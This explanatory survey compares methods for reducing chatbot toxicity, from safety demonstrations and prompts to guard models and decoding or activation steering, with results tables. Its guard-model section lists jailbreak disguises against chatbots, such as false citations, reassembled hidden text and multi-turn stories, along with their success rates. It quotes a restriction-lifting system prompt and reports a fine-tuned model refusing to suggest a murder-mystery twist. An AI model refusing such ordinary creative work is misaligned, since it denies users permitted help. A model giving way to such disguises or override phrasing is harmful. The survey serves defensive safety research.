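The table gives the results for OPT-6.7B on DiaSafety. The first three columns show the percentage of replies that each measure rated safe. "Fits the context" is the percentage that an automatic scorer accepted as following from the user's message. For the last column, GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of replies and picked the more helpful, relevant, detailed and respectful one.

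| Version of OPT-6.7B | Context-reading classifier | Perspective | Word list | Fits the context | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 57.79% | 74.35% | 86.66% | 87.96% | 42.87% |
| Ten demonstrations | 77.57% | 89.33% | 94.22% | 87.03% | 69.14% |
| Fine-tuned | 74.23% | 94.53% | 97.66% | 73.50% | 41.89% |
| Director | 79.82% | 97.53% | 98.54% | 72.01% | 42.96% |

Self-Debias, a method that steers decoding without training, reached 67.15% on the classifier, which leaves it well behind the other three.

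Director scores best on all three safety measures, but second place depends on the measure. Demonstrations beat fine-tuning by about three points on the classifier but trail it by about five on Perspective. Meade and colleagues suspect that Perspective underrates their demonstration method because it scores each reply without the rest of the conversation and can misclassify an objection as an insult.

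That can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned model also learned from ProsocialDialog's objections. But its training data included apologies and small talk too, which Perspective rates as harmless even when they are poor answers. This is consistent with the context scores, which fell by about 15 points with both fine-tuning and Director but by less than one point with demonstrations.

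The classifier is the better measure of toxic agreement because its input also includes the user's message. But it may overrate Director, because two of the three datasets used to train it were also used to train Director. Some of Director's 2.25-point lead could come from this overlap.

People also compared replies from the largest OPT model with demonstrations against replies from two opponents. One was the same model without demonstrations, and the other was BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta built from the same OPT model and fine-tuned on data including SaFeRDialogues. For 150 messages from each of two datasets, annotators chose the more prosocial, engaging and coherent reply, with three annotators for each choice. Each cell gives the percentage of wins for demonstrations, then for the opponent. The rest were ties.

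| Messages | Opponent | Prosocial | Engaging | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProsocialDialog | Untreated OPT-30B | 71 to 9 | 35 to 46 | 54 to 14 |
| ProsocialDialog | BlenderBot 3 | 79 to 4 | 56 to 23 | 56 to 6 |
| DiaSafety | Untreated OPT-30B | 57 to 14 | 54 to 27 | 50 to 17 |
| DiaSafety | BlenderBot 3 | 62 to 11 | 55 to 22 | 46 to 11 |

Demonstrations won every comparison except one on ProsocialDialog, where annotators found the model without them more engaging. The DiaSafety results are more informative because the demonstrations and test messages came from different collections. The wins over BlenderBot 3 are weaker evidence against fine-tuning than they look, because SaFeRDialogues is about answering complaints and these messages tested something else. The fine-tuned OPT-6.7B would have been a fairer comparison, but human annotators didn't judge it.

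### How few examples are enough

A developer who has just found a new failure won't have 42,304 examples of the right response to it, so Meade and colleagues repeated the test with collections of 4,230 conversations and of just ten. Even the collection of ten made replies substantially safer. The prompt has room for ten conversations, so with the smallest collection the retriever includes them all and every message gets the same examples.

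Other variations suggest that the model copies a fairly general pattern. The order of the demonstrations made little difference. Swapping the safe replies, so that each unsafe remark got a reply meant for another, did not reduce safety, but shuffling all the utterances, safe and unsafe, did. Ordinary conversations helped less than safety demonstrations. Apparently the demonstrations must show objections following offensive remarks, but the particular objection matters little. This makes a quick correction easy to write, but it is unclear whether an example for a subtle new failure would teach the model anything specific to that failure.

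The demonstrations and test conversations were at most two exchanges long, whereas real users can draw unsafe replies from a chatbot over many turns. The system also fetched demonstrations for every message, including harmless ones. All the demonstrations came from a dataset that crowdworkers had already written, so the experiment saved on training but still depended on human labour.

### One prompt for every conversation

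If ten fixed examples can provide much of the benefit, a developer may not need a retriever. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues placed the same 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before every exchange. Two of the researchers, who worked at Anthropic, wrote them without much planning. The conversations show a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, but none shows it refusing a dangerous request or objecting to bad behaviour.

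The prompt still reduced toxicity. The team gave models of different sizes 500 toxic and 500 harmless openings from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the continuations automatically. Without the prompt, larger models were more toxic. For toxic openings, the reduction from the prompt grew with model size and became marked at about 12 billion weights. The prompt seemed to confuse small models, which wrote worse computer code with it, while the two largest models wrote better code. Prompting may therefore look weaker in experiments on small chatbots than it would on large ones.

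A prompt also does something different from training on the same text. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model expects 64 next. A model trained on that list does not start its next conversation expecting 64, though it may become more inclined to count. Askell and colleagues wanted the effect of the prompt without having to process 4,600 words each time, so they devised context distillation. It trains a copy of the model to make the predictions without the prompt that the original makes with it. The copy minimises

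L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

where C is the prompt, X is ordinary text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. D_KL measures how far the copy's probabilities are from the original's, and it is zero when they match. The distilled models were about as non-toxic as the prompted ones, although people testing them slightly preferred the prompted version. This needs no labelled dialogues, but it gives up the main attraction of prompting, because a change to the prompt means another round of training.

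Askell and colleagues did not expect prompts to be enough. They noted that methods designed specifically to reduce toxicity, including fine-tuning and filtering, can cut it much further. They also worried that a prompted model only imitates a well-behaved assistant and may, for example, imply that it can book a flight when it can't.

A later method called URIAL used a much shorter prompt and got closer to the results of full training. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much fine-tuning changes a model's replies. They compared each token in a fine-tuned Llama 2 model's replies with the tokens the original model ranked highest at the same point. The original model ranked the same token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. Most of the other tokens concerned style or safety, such as "However", "sorry" and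 "cannot". The researchers concluded that fine-tuning mainly teaches a manner of speaking, which a prompt could supply instead.

This argument is less reassuring for toxicity, because the few tokens that changed include the ones that start a refusal or an objection, and everything after them depends on that start. A model will usually give reasons for disagreeing if it begins with "I disagree", but not if it begins with "So true". Still, a prompt that changes these opening words could do much to reduce toxicity.

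URIAL's standard prompt contains a general description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example answers. It comes to 1,011 tokens. One example asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The model answer sympathises, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests better ways to deal with the friend. To test safety, the researchers gave the models 200 malicious or provocative instructions, and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 (worst) to 5:

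| Model | No examples | Three examples | Eight examples | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.57 | 4.29 | 4.97 | 5.00 |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.92 | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.50 | 4.96 | – | 5.00 |

The larger Llama model scored 4.88 with a single example, which was about renewable energy, so the general description and the tone must account for most of that score. This agrees with Askell and colleagues' findings. On the smaller Llama model, going from three examples to eight improved safety but lowered the scores for helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement.

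Lin and colleagues also tried retrieving examples to match each instruction, but the smaller Llama model then scored only 2.17 for safety. These examples came from 800,000 general instructions and answers instead of a collection of safe replies, so the result doesn't contradict the success of retrieval on DiaSafety.

The prompted model behaved better than the trained one in one respect. The fine-tuned Llama 2 70B refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery on the grounds that it might be harmful, while URIAL kept what the researchers call a flexible balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. However, they don't recommend replacing fine-tuning everywhere, and the safety test covered harmful requests more than insults or agreement with insults.

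### Safety instructions for trained chatbots

Operators today usually take a model already fine-tuned for chat and add a system prompt, which may include a line such as "Never provide harmful, unethical, or illegal information." In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) investigated what such a line does inside the model. They ran 17 fine-tuned open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 100 ordinary questions. Each model answered every question without a system prompt and with each of 20 system prompts, one of them blank.

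A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The researchers compared these numbers with and without the system prompt, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are the tables of numbers for one layer under the two conditions, after subtracting each column's average, and ‖·‖ is the overall size of a table. A score of 1 means the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both tables, and 0 means the two tables have nothing in common. A layer counted as changed if its average score fell below 0.95.

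Across the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a character, such as a Shakespearean actor, changed 50.3% of the layers on average. Formatting instructions changed 44.5%. Safety prompts changed 7.3%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the 4.9% for minimal prompts such as "You are an AI." In Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, character prompts changed about 65 layers and safety prompts changed about 7. The prompt "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." produced almost the same layer-by-layer profile as the safety prompts.

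A simple classifier could identify the kind of system prompt from the activations in any layer, with an average accuracy of 97.8%. Usama and Chang conclude that the models encode the safety instruction but barely act on it, and they offer this as an explanation for why clever users can get round safety prompts.

The measurements don't show that safety prompts are weak, because all 100 questions were ordinary ones. A rule against harmful answers shouldn't change how a model explains a recipe or a historical event, so an operator would want a small effect there. To show that the prompts are weak, the researchers would need to repeat the comparison on hateful or dangerous messages. The similar profiles for restrictive and permissive prompts also prove less than they seem to, because CKA measures how much a layer changes, not whether the change makes a refusal more or less likely. The results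 do give operators a reason to test a safety prompt on abusive messages before relying on it.

### Letting a second model read the rules

Operators can also give the rules to a second model that screens messages and replies. The usual safety classifier isn't given the rules its annotators followed, so changing the rules requires new labels and more training. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) adds that a chatbot's built-in safety follows its developer's principles, which are often vague and which the company using the chatbot can't change.

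In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each model takes a written policy and some content, such as a single message or a whole chat, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. The operator can read the reasoning. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a policy of this kind, which lists under each heading what breaks the rule and what is allowed. For example, it forbids recommending specific investments without a disclaimer but permits general information. The label is 1 for a violation and 0 for none.

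If a chatbot replied "They sure do" when a user said women belong at home, its operator could add a policy rule against agreeing with demeaning remarks about a group, while allowing the chatbot to quote such a remark in order to reject it. The new rule would apply from the next message. Other systems let the rules vary from one request to another. With *OpenGuardrails* (2025), a bank could screen for fraudulent advice while a creative-writing site turns off the filter for political content.

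OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests how well the models follow several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if it matches the expert labels on every policy. The 120b model got 46.3% right, compared with 32.5% for the model it was built from and 43.2% for GPT-5 Thinking, a much bigger general model. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the 120b model reached an F1 of 79.3, slightly below GPT-5 Thinking's 81.0.

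The model applies unfamiliar rules fairly well, but fewer than half of its answers were right on all the policies at once. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. It also says that the reasoning takes too much time and computing power to run on everything, so internally it uses small, fast classifiers to decide what needs a closer look. The approach still depends on human judgement, because OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which gpt-oss-safeguard is modelled, by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. However, an operator doesn't have to repeat this work for each new rule.

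This approach is particularly weak at catching harm that the text only implies. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested the larger gpt-oss-safeguard on instructions to household robots. One asked a robot to turn on the stove and mentioned that the cat climbs onto it every evening and will burn her paws. The model flagged none of the 51 instructions written at that level of explicitness. Across all three levels of implied harm, it missed 69% of harmful instructions under one policy and 74% under another. Both policies followed the categories of existing safety classifiers, so a policy written for robots might have worked better. But the same weakness could affect checks on chatbots, because their agreement with toxic statements is often implied too.

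### Passing a warning to the chatbot

A screening model usually either lets a message through or blocks it. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) added a third option, passing the message on with a written warning. (This is a different team from the one behind Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.) The method suits operators who rent a model over the internet and can't change its weights or decoding. A "defender" reads each request first. If it finds the request clearly unsafe, it sends back a refusal, and the chatbot never sees the message. Otherwise it puts a short safety report in front of the request, and the chatbot reads both.

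The defender has two versions. The quick one runs Qwen3Guard, a small safety classifier, once and puts the result into a fixed form, about 28 tokens long, with a safety level and a list of risks. The slow one is an agent, a language model that can call other programs. It may extract the people and objects in a request, search for known tricks or run further classifiers, and continues until it has enough evidence or reaches a step limit. Its report also includes a summary of the analysis and a recommendation to allow, flag or block the request.

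The team tested both with disguised harmful requests. The table shows how often each kind of disguise worked on the final answers of Qwen3-Thinking, one of the study's four chatbots, using requests from the AdvBench collection. The last two columns are for the agent, running on two different language models.

| Disguise | No defence | Quick check | Agent (DeepSeek-V3.2) | Agent (GPT-OSS-20B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
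| False citations | 82% | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| Hidden text that the chatbot reassembles | 98% | 67% | 1% | 15% |
| Story in one message | 75% | 46% | 7% | 26% |
| Story over several messages | 100% | 69% | 54% | 50% |
| Automated attack on the chatbot's reasoning | 88% | 70% | 54% | 27% |

Both versions helped against every disguise, and the agent usually helped more. But half of the attacks that unfolded over several messages still succeeded.

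These percentages probably overstate the danger in some rows. Xu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list. With false citations, 82% of the undefended chatbot's answers counted as successes, yet a second language model gave the answers an average harm rating of 1.00, the safest possible score. Many of the answers counted as successes must have been safe but worded differently from the phrases on the list.

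The success rates also combine requests that the defender blocked with requests that the chatbot answered after reading a report, so they don't isolate the effect of the report, which is the new part of the method. Every request was an attack, so the results don't measure whether the warnings make a chatbot too cautious with harmless messages.

A report can also be wrong. One request was for help with an "educational framework" about the methods of identity thieves. The quick check rated it safe and listed no risks, and the chatbot then praised the framework as ethically sound. The agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged the same request as suspicious, and the chatbot became cautious. The agent running on GPT-OSS-20B blocked it.

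## The case for steering the model while it generates a reply

A rule in the prompt helps only if the model follows it, and a weak model may not. *GrounDial* (Kim, Dai and colleagues, 2024; not the ProsocialDialog team) gives an example from a small version of BlenderBot. A user says they plan to let a baby play with a green rattlesnake. Even with social rules placed before the message, the chatbot answers, "That sounds like a good idea. I hope it doesn't bite your baby."

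Supporters of steering prefer changing the model's computation to adding text to its prompt. While the model generates a reply, a program alters the token probabilities, or the internal numbers that produce them, and leaves the weights unchanged. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. Deng and Raffel (2023) also argue in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* that training can make a model worse at handling text unlike the training examples, and that developers can't transfer the result to another model. Developers can often use one steering program with many models.

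### Comparing two sets of probabilities

One way to find out which words a model associates with abuse is to prompt it for abuse. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, built a method on this idea, known as Self-Debias, which needs no labelled data and no second model. Each decoding step works like this:

1. The model computes the probability of every possible next token as usual.
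2. It computes them again with an introduction in front of the text, such as "The following text contains a threat:".
3. A program lowers the probability of each token that the introduction made more likely.

Call the ordinary probability of a token p(w) and its probability after the introduction p_bad(w). The new probability is

p_new(w) = s(w) × p(w) ÷ Z

where s(w) = 1 if p(w) is at least as large as p_bad(w), and s(w) = e^(λ × (p(w) − p_bad(w))) otherwise. Z rescales the results, as in Director, and a larger λ gives a stronger penalty.

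Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also compare probabilities, but they take them from two extra models. They train an "expert" on harmless comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, then combine both with the original model:

P_new = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the raw token scores of the original model, the expert and the anti-expert, and softmax is the function that turns raw scores into probabilities. The same rule in terms of probabilities is

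P_new(w) = P(w) × (P⁺(w) ÷ P⁻(w))^α ÷ Z

A token gains if the expert finds it likelier than the anti-expert does, and α sets how much.

Suppose a reply to a sexist remark begins with "I" and only three tokens can follow. The table gives invented probabilities for each token. To keep the comparison simple, the anti-expert assigns the same probabilities as the model does after Self-Debias's toxic introduction.

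| | "agree" | "disagree" | "see" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After toxic introduction, or anti-expert | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Expert | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Result of Self-Debias, λ = 10 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| Result of DExperts, α = 2 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

For Self-Debias, the introduction made only "agree" more likely, by 0.2. The penalty on "agree" is e^(−2), or about 0.135, which reduces its probability from 0.60 to 0.081. The other two tokens stay at 0.10 and 0.30, and dividing all three values by their sum gives the result in the table. For DExperts, the ratios of expert to anti-expert are 0.5, 6 and 2. Squaring them and multiplying by the original probabilities gives 0.15, 3.6 and 1.2 before rescaling.

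Self-Debias can only lower the probability of bad tokens. "See" is still three times as likely as "disagree", so the most probable reply changes from agreement to "I see", which leaves the remark unchallenged. DExperts can favour one acceptable token over another, so it could raise "disagree" relative to "see" if its expert has learned to prefer disagreement.

### What the comparisons achieved

Schick and colleagues tested Self-Debias on GPT2-XL with 1,225 sentence openings that tend to lead language models into toxic text. Perspective rated 61.1% of the ordinary continuations toxic, compared with 45.7% when Self-Debias was set to λ = 10 and 29.5% at the stronger setting, λ = 100. The stronger setting made GPT2-XL modestly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, raising its perplexity from 17.5 to 21.4. A perplexity of 17.5 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing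 among 17.5 equally likely tokens.

Crowdworkers confirmed the trend on 100 of the openings. They judged 39.0% of ordinary continuations toxic, compared with 19.7% of those from Self-Debias with λ = 100. Perspective's figures for the same texts were higher, at 69% and 31%, but the proportional drop was similar. The workers also rated the steered text slightly more fluent and coherent.

Schick and colleagues prompt for toxic text in order to avoid it. They point out that the models of the time handled negation badly, and that even a person who reads "The following text is not racist" will expect something to do with race. Their approach leaves most tokens alone. It can also handle several faults at once by running one introduction for each fault and applying the largest penalty.

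The method depends on the model recognising abuse, which small models do poorly. When Schick and colleagues asked models whether a text contained a threat, an insult or some other fault, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than guessing. GPT2-XL was right 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest model they tried, which has 11 billion weights, was right 87.3% of the time. This undermines part of the case for steering, since small models are also the most likely to ignore a prompt. Self-Debias sometimes had no effect even on GPT2-XL. With λ = 10, the model continued a quotation from a police report with the same repeated death threat it had produced without Self-Debias.

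DExperts relies on human labels of toxicity instead. Liu and colleagues trained the anti-expert on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the expert on about 1.4 million that none had. They then steered GPT-2 Large on 10,000 harmless sentence openings, sampled 25 continuations of each, and measured the continuations' perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

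| System | Openings with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.45 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.61 |
| GPT-2 Large after more training on harmless web text | 36.0% | 31.21 |
| DExperts without the expert | 19.1% | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small experts | 11.8% | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large experts | 12.8% | 32.41 |

The expert alone was barely safer than GPT-2, so the improvement comes from the contrast between the two extra models. That contrast can detect toxicity in ordinary words. After "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", the anti-expert gives "her" a higher probability than "his", although neither word would appear on a list of insults.

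Human raters saw a smaller difference, judging DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. This is unsurprising because the openings were harmless and the raters compared one continuation from each model, while the automatic measure counted the most toxic of 25.

Two further results support the claim that steering is quick and portable. DExperts reduced toxicity to about the level of the best earlier method in the comparison after about three minutes of training on roughly 650 toxic comments, using one graphics processor. Liu and colleagues also steered a small GPT-3 model that they could reach only through OpenAI's service. They could see the probabilities of only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but that was enough to cut the share of openings with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

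All of this evidence comes from models continuing web text. The annotators judged comments, not replies to a user, so the expert models weren't directly trained on replies that agree with toxic statements. When Meade and colleagues tried Self-Debias on conversations, it did much worse than safety demonstrations, which suggests that success at continuing sentences doesn't fully carry over to chat.

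### Rewarding safer tokens

Deng and Raffel replace the two experts with one small reward model, which scores text from 0 to 1. Their method, RAD, takes the k most probable next tokens, tries adding each to the text and scores the results. It then computes

P_new = softmax(z + βρ)

where z holds the raw scores of the k tokens and ρ holds their rewards. With β = 50, a token whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gains a factor of e^5, or about 148, over it. Even small differences in reward can therefore decide the choice.

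The reward model has to score unfinished sentences, so Deng and Raffel trained it to predict the final human rating from every prefix of a comment, weighting longer prefixes more heavily. They trained it on two million annotated comments from the collection Liu and colleagues used. In their test, RAD had the lowest average toxicity of any method and matched the best methods that retrain the model. The same small reward model also worked on LLaMA models with up to 65 billion weights.

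A reward model may be unnecessary if the chatbot's own internal numbers already separate toxic text from harmless text. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, run labelled examples through the model and record the list of numbers it produces for the last token of each. They average the lists for harmless examples (μ₁) and for toxic ones (μ₂), and draw a flat boundary through the midpoint between the averages. For a new text with numbers g, the signed distance from the boundary is

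m = wᵀ(g − b) ÷ ‖w‖, with b = (μ₁ + μ₂) ÷ 2 and w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ 2

Σ describes how the examples spread around their averages. A positive m means the text is on the harmless side. Ko and colleagues' method, SASA, computes m for the candidate tokens, rescales the results with a softmax and adds β times each to the token's raw score. They report a toxicity of 0.426 on difficult sentence openings, against 0.481 for RAD at a similar perplexity. The labelled examples can be pairs of messages and replies, so SASA could in principle learn to recognise toxic agreement, but the three benchmarks used to test it measure only the toxicity of the generated text.

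RAD and SASA leave the operator to choose β by trial and error. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, calculate the trade-off from a stated limit on harm. They use one scorer for helpfulness, r, and another for harm, c, both trained on human preference labels, and rank replies by

r − λc

A question about how to frighten a neighbour might have three candidate replies. The first has a helpfulness score of 3 and a harm score of 4, the second has 2 and 1, and the third, a refusal, has 0.5 and −1. A reply's total is its helpfulness score minus λ times its harm score. With λ = 0, the first reply has the highest total. With λ = 0.6, the totals are 0.6, 1.4 and 1.1, so the second is highest. With λ = 2, the refusal is highest. Average harm falls as λ rises, so a program can sample replies to a small set of prompts and search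 for the smallest λ that keeps average harm within the limit.

The guarantee, which holds on average, applies only when the program judges complete replies. To apply it token by token, the program would have to consider every way the reply might continue, which is impossible in practice. In experiments on Llama 3.2 3B, the method likewise did best when the model wrote several complete replies and the program kept the highest-scoring one. Automatic scorers rated the token-by-token versions less helpful than the model with ordinary instruction training and no safety treatment. A model fine-tuned to maximise helpfulness under the same kind of limit on harm had the best overall balance of helpfulness and safety.

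GPT-4o-mini, used as a second judge, also ranked that fine-tuned model first, but its ratings hardly changed between λ values of 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it doesn't clearly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised scorers. Alternatively, the improvement may appear mainly in ratings from scorers similar to the ones that guided the choice.

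### Changing the internal numbers

Activation steering changes the numbers passed between the model's layers rather than changing the token probabilities directly. A developer runs the model on harmful and harmless examples, averages the numbers at some layer for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction that roughly represents harmfulness or refusal. While the model is answering, a program adds a multiple of this direction to the numbers at that layer, and the later layers compute the reply from the altered numbers.

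Steering by a fixed amount can be too strong for some messages and too weak for others. AdaSteer, a method from 2025, sets the strength for each message according to where the model's activations for that message lie along the two directions. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, tested it on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, using directions derived from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. On 2,000 harmful requests disguised in ways such as role play or fiction, AdaSteer reduced the number of replies flagged by a moderation service from 218 to 85. On 400 plainly worded harmful requests, the number rose from 17 to 22. The 256 pairs came from the same collection as the disguised requests, which may be why the directions worked better on those requests.

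### Pushing a reply towards written rules

All these methods need examples or descriptions of bad text. Kim, Dai and colleagues instead start from rules of thumb for the behaviour they want, such as "It's wrong to torture animals." Their method, GrounDial, combines a prompt with steering so each can make up for the other's weakness.

1. A dense retriever, like the one Meade and colleagues used for demonstrations, compares the user's message with every stored rule. It computes the cosine similarity between the message's list of numbers, a, and the rule's, b, which is (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖). The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common.
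2. The program places the three most similar rules in front of the message. Kim, Dai and colleagues tried other ways of presenting the rules, but this worked best.
3. Before the chatbot picks each token, the program shifts the probabilities towards the words in the rules.

When a user has been laughing at a broken-hearted girl, the retriever finds "It is not good to laugh at people" and two similar rules. The annotator's own rule for that conversation was "It's wrong to act cruel to others", so the retriever can find suitable guidance without finding the exact rule.

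The third step borrows from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system to earn a higher reward. The reward at step t is

R_t = CE(π_t, π*_t) − β × KL(π_t ‖ π*_t)

The terms have these meanings:

- π_t is the list of probabilities that the chatbot gives to all possible next tokens.
- π*_t is the target. It has a 1 for each token that occurs in the retrieved rules and a 0 for every other token.
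- CE stands for cross-entropy, which compares the chatbot's probabilities with the target. This term is meant to draw the reply towards the rule's words.
- KL measures the gap between the two, as in context distillation. According to the paper, it stops the reply from straying too far from what the chatbot would have said anyway.
- β sets the weight of the KL term. In the experiments it was 0.01, and the program made one adjustment per token.

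The printed formula doesn't quite match this description. Cross-entropy normally grows as two distributions move apart, so maximising it would push the reply away from the rule. The cross-entropy term makes sense only if its sign is reversed. The KL term compares the chatbot's probabilities with the rule, not with the original probabilities, so it can't keep the reply near the original. In practice, the reply probably stays close to the original because the method makes only one small adjustment per token.

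The target also doesn't capture word order. For the rule about animals, it promotes both "torture" and "wrong" at every step. The chatbot can work out how the words fit together only from the copy of the rule in the prompt.

Kim and colleagues tested GrounDial on a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot model, using opening messages from the ProsocialDialog test set. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on opening exchanges from the training set. The safety score is the share of replies rated safe, averaged over three classifiers. The agreement score is the share of replies that another classifier labelled as agreeing with the annotator's rule for that conversation.

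| Version of BlenderBot | Safety | Agreement with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.670 | 0.320 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.872 | 0.392 |
| Rules in the prompt only | 0.673 | 0.465 |
| Steered decoding only | 0.836 | 0.386 |
| Both (GrounDial) | 0.774 | 0.464 |

GrounDial's safety score was almost ten points below the fine-tuned model's, with about 23 unsafe replies in every hundred instead of 13. GrounDial achieved only half of the improvement that fine-tuning did, though the paper calls the two scores "comparable". The word better fits steered decoding alone, which came within four points of the fine-tuned model.

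Oddly, adding the rules to the prompt made the steered chatbot less safe. The example replies suggest one reason. With steering alone, the chatbot asks whether the rattlesnake is a pet, which is useless but inoffensive. With the rules alone, it can still endorse the plan, and some of that tendency may remain when the two are combined. The classifiers may also flag replies that repeat the rule's mention of torture or drink-driving, as they seem to have done with the rule-writing chatbot Prost.

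GrounDial scored about seven points higher than the fine-tuned model on agreement. This lead has some value because a chatbot can score well on safety by changing the subject. When a user described chopping up live pigs at a deli, the fine-tuned model asked why anyone would chop up dead pigs, while GrounDial told the user that doing so was wrong. But the rules in the prompt achieved the same agreement score alone, so the steering did not contribute to it.

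The test also favoured GrounDial because its 6,868 stored rules came from the test conversations, so the collection contained the right rule for every message. The fine-tuned model had no access to those rules. The retriever put the exact rule among its top three for 28% of messages, and many of its other choices were close in meaning. With randomly chosen rules, agreement was 0.337, hardly better than with none. An operator whose rules don't cover a new kind of abuse could expect results closer to that.

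Kim, Dai and colleagues also asked ChatGPT which of two replies showed more concern and did more to discourage the user. GrounDial won 71.54% of comparisons against the original BlenderBot but 40.02% against the fine-tuned version. GrounDial's replies contained misspellings such as "tortue" and "don;t", which the researchers hoped a better reward formula would prevent.

### Adjusting the input without changing its words

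GrounDial's reward depends on matching words. A toxicity scorer would be a more direct guide, but it usually scores finished text and doesn't show which internal numbers to change. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) find those changes by trial and error. Their method, TIDE, changes the input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer.

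1. The model continues the prompt, and Perspective scores the continuation. If the score is below 0.5, the program stops.
2. Otherwise, the program makes several copies of the embeddings and adds different random noise to each. The model continues every copy, and Perspective scores the results.
3. The program estimates which direction makes the continuation more toxic, and moves the embeddings a fixed distance the opposite way.
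4. It repeats the process from the new position, up to ten times.

The estimate in the third step is

g = (1 ÷ N) × Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) ÷ μ] × Uᵢ

X is the current set of embeddings, Φ is the toxicity of the resulting text, Uᵢ is the random noise in copy i, μ is the size of the noise and N is the number of copies. Suppose the toxicity is 0.8, μ is 0.1 and there are two copies, which score 0.6 and 0.9. Dividing each change in toxicity by μ gives weights of −2 and +1, so g = (−2U₁ + U₂) ÷ 2. Moving against g takes the embeddings towards the first copy's noise and away from the second's. The program needs only ordinary runs of the model (forward passes), not access to the model's own weights.

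The altered embeddings always stayed closest to those of the original tokens, so converting them back into text would produce the same prompt, even though the model's input had changed slightly.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on GPT-2 Large, generating three continuations for each of 1,199 difficult sentence openings. They counted an opening as toxic if at least one continuation scored above 0.5. They also reran earlier methods under the same conditions, including DeStein and Toxification Reversal, which are both forms of activation steering.

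| Method | Toxic openings | Average score of the worst continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 63.9% | 0.591 | 4.13 |
| SASA, β = 50 | 62.4% | 0.580 | 4.18 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.527 | 4.18 |
| Toxification Reversal | 32.1% | 0.334 | 6.63 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 12.0% | 0.209 | 5.50 |
| DeStein | 6.2% | 0.116 | 8.72 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 4.6% | 0.134 | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.156 | 5.53 |

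SASA and DExperts did far worse here than in their own papers. The main reason, at least for SASA, seems to be the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Saglam and Kalogerias used 0.1, where the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and SASA's adjustments were too small to change which token that was. At a temperature of 1.0, with 25 continuations of each opening, SASA cut the share of openings that led to toxic continuations from 99.1% to as little as 44.3%. An operator can't assume that a published result will hold at a different temperature.

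TIDE's 0.3% is less impressive than it looks, because Perspective both guides the search and scores the result. TIDE searches until it finds a continuation that Perspective scores below 0.5, and the test then counts continuations that score above 0.5. DeStein and the stronger version of RAD did better than TIDE on the average score of the worst continuation, which depends less on this threshold, but their text was less fluent.

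To check for this, the researchers scored the same continuations with Detoxify, a separate toxicity classifier. They compared TIDE with whichever setting of RAD had the closest perplexity:

| Model | TIDE | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.114 | 0.121 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.112 | 0.145 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.091 | 0.237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.123 | 0.127 |

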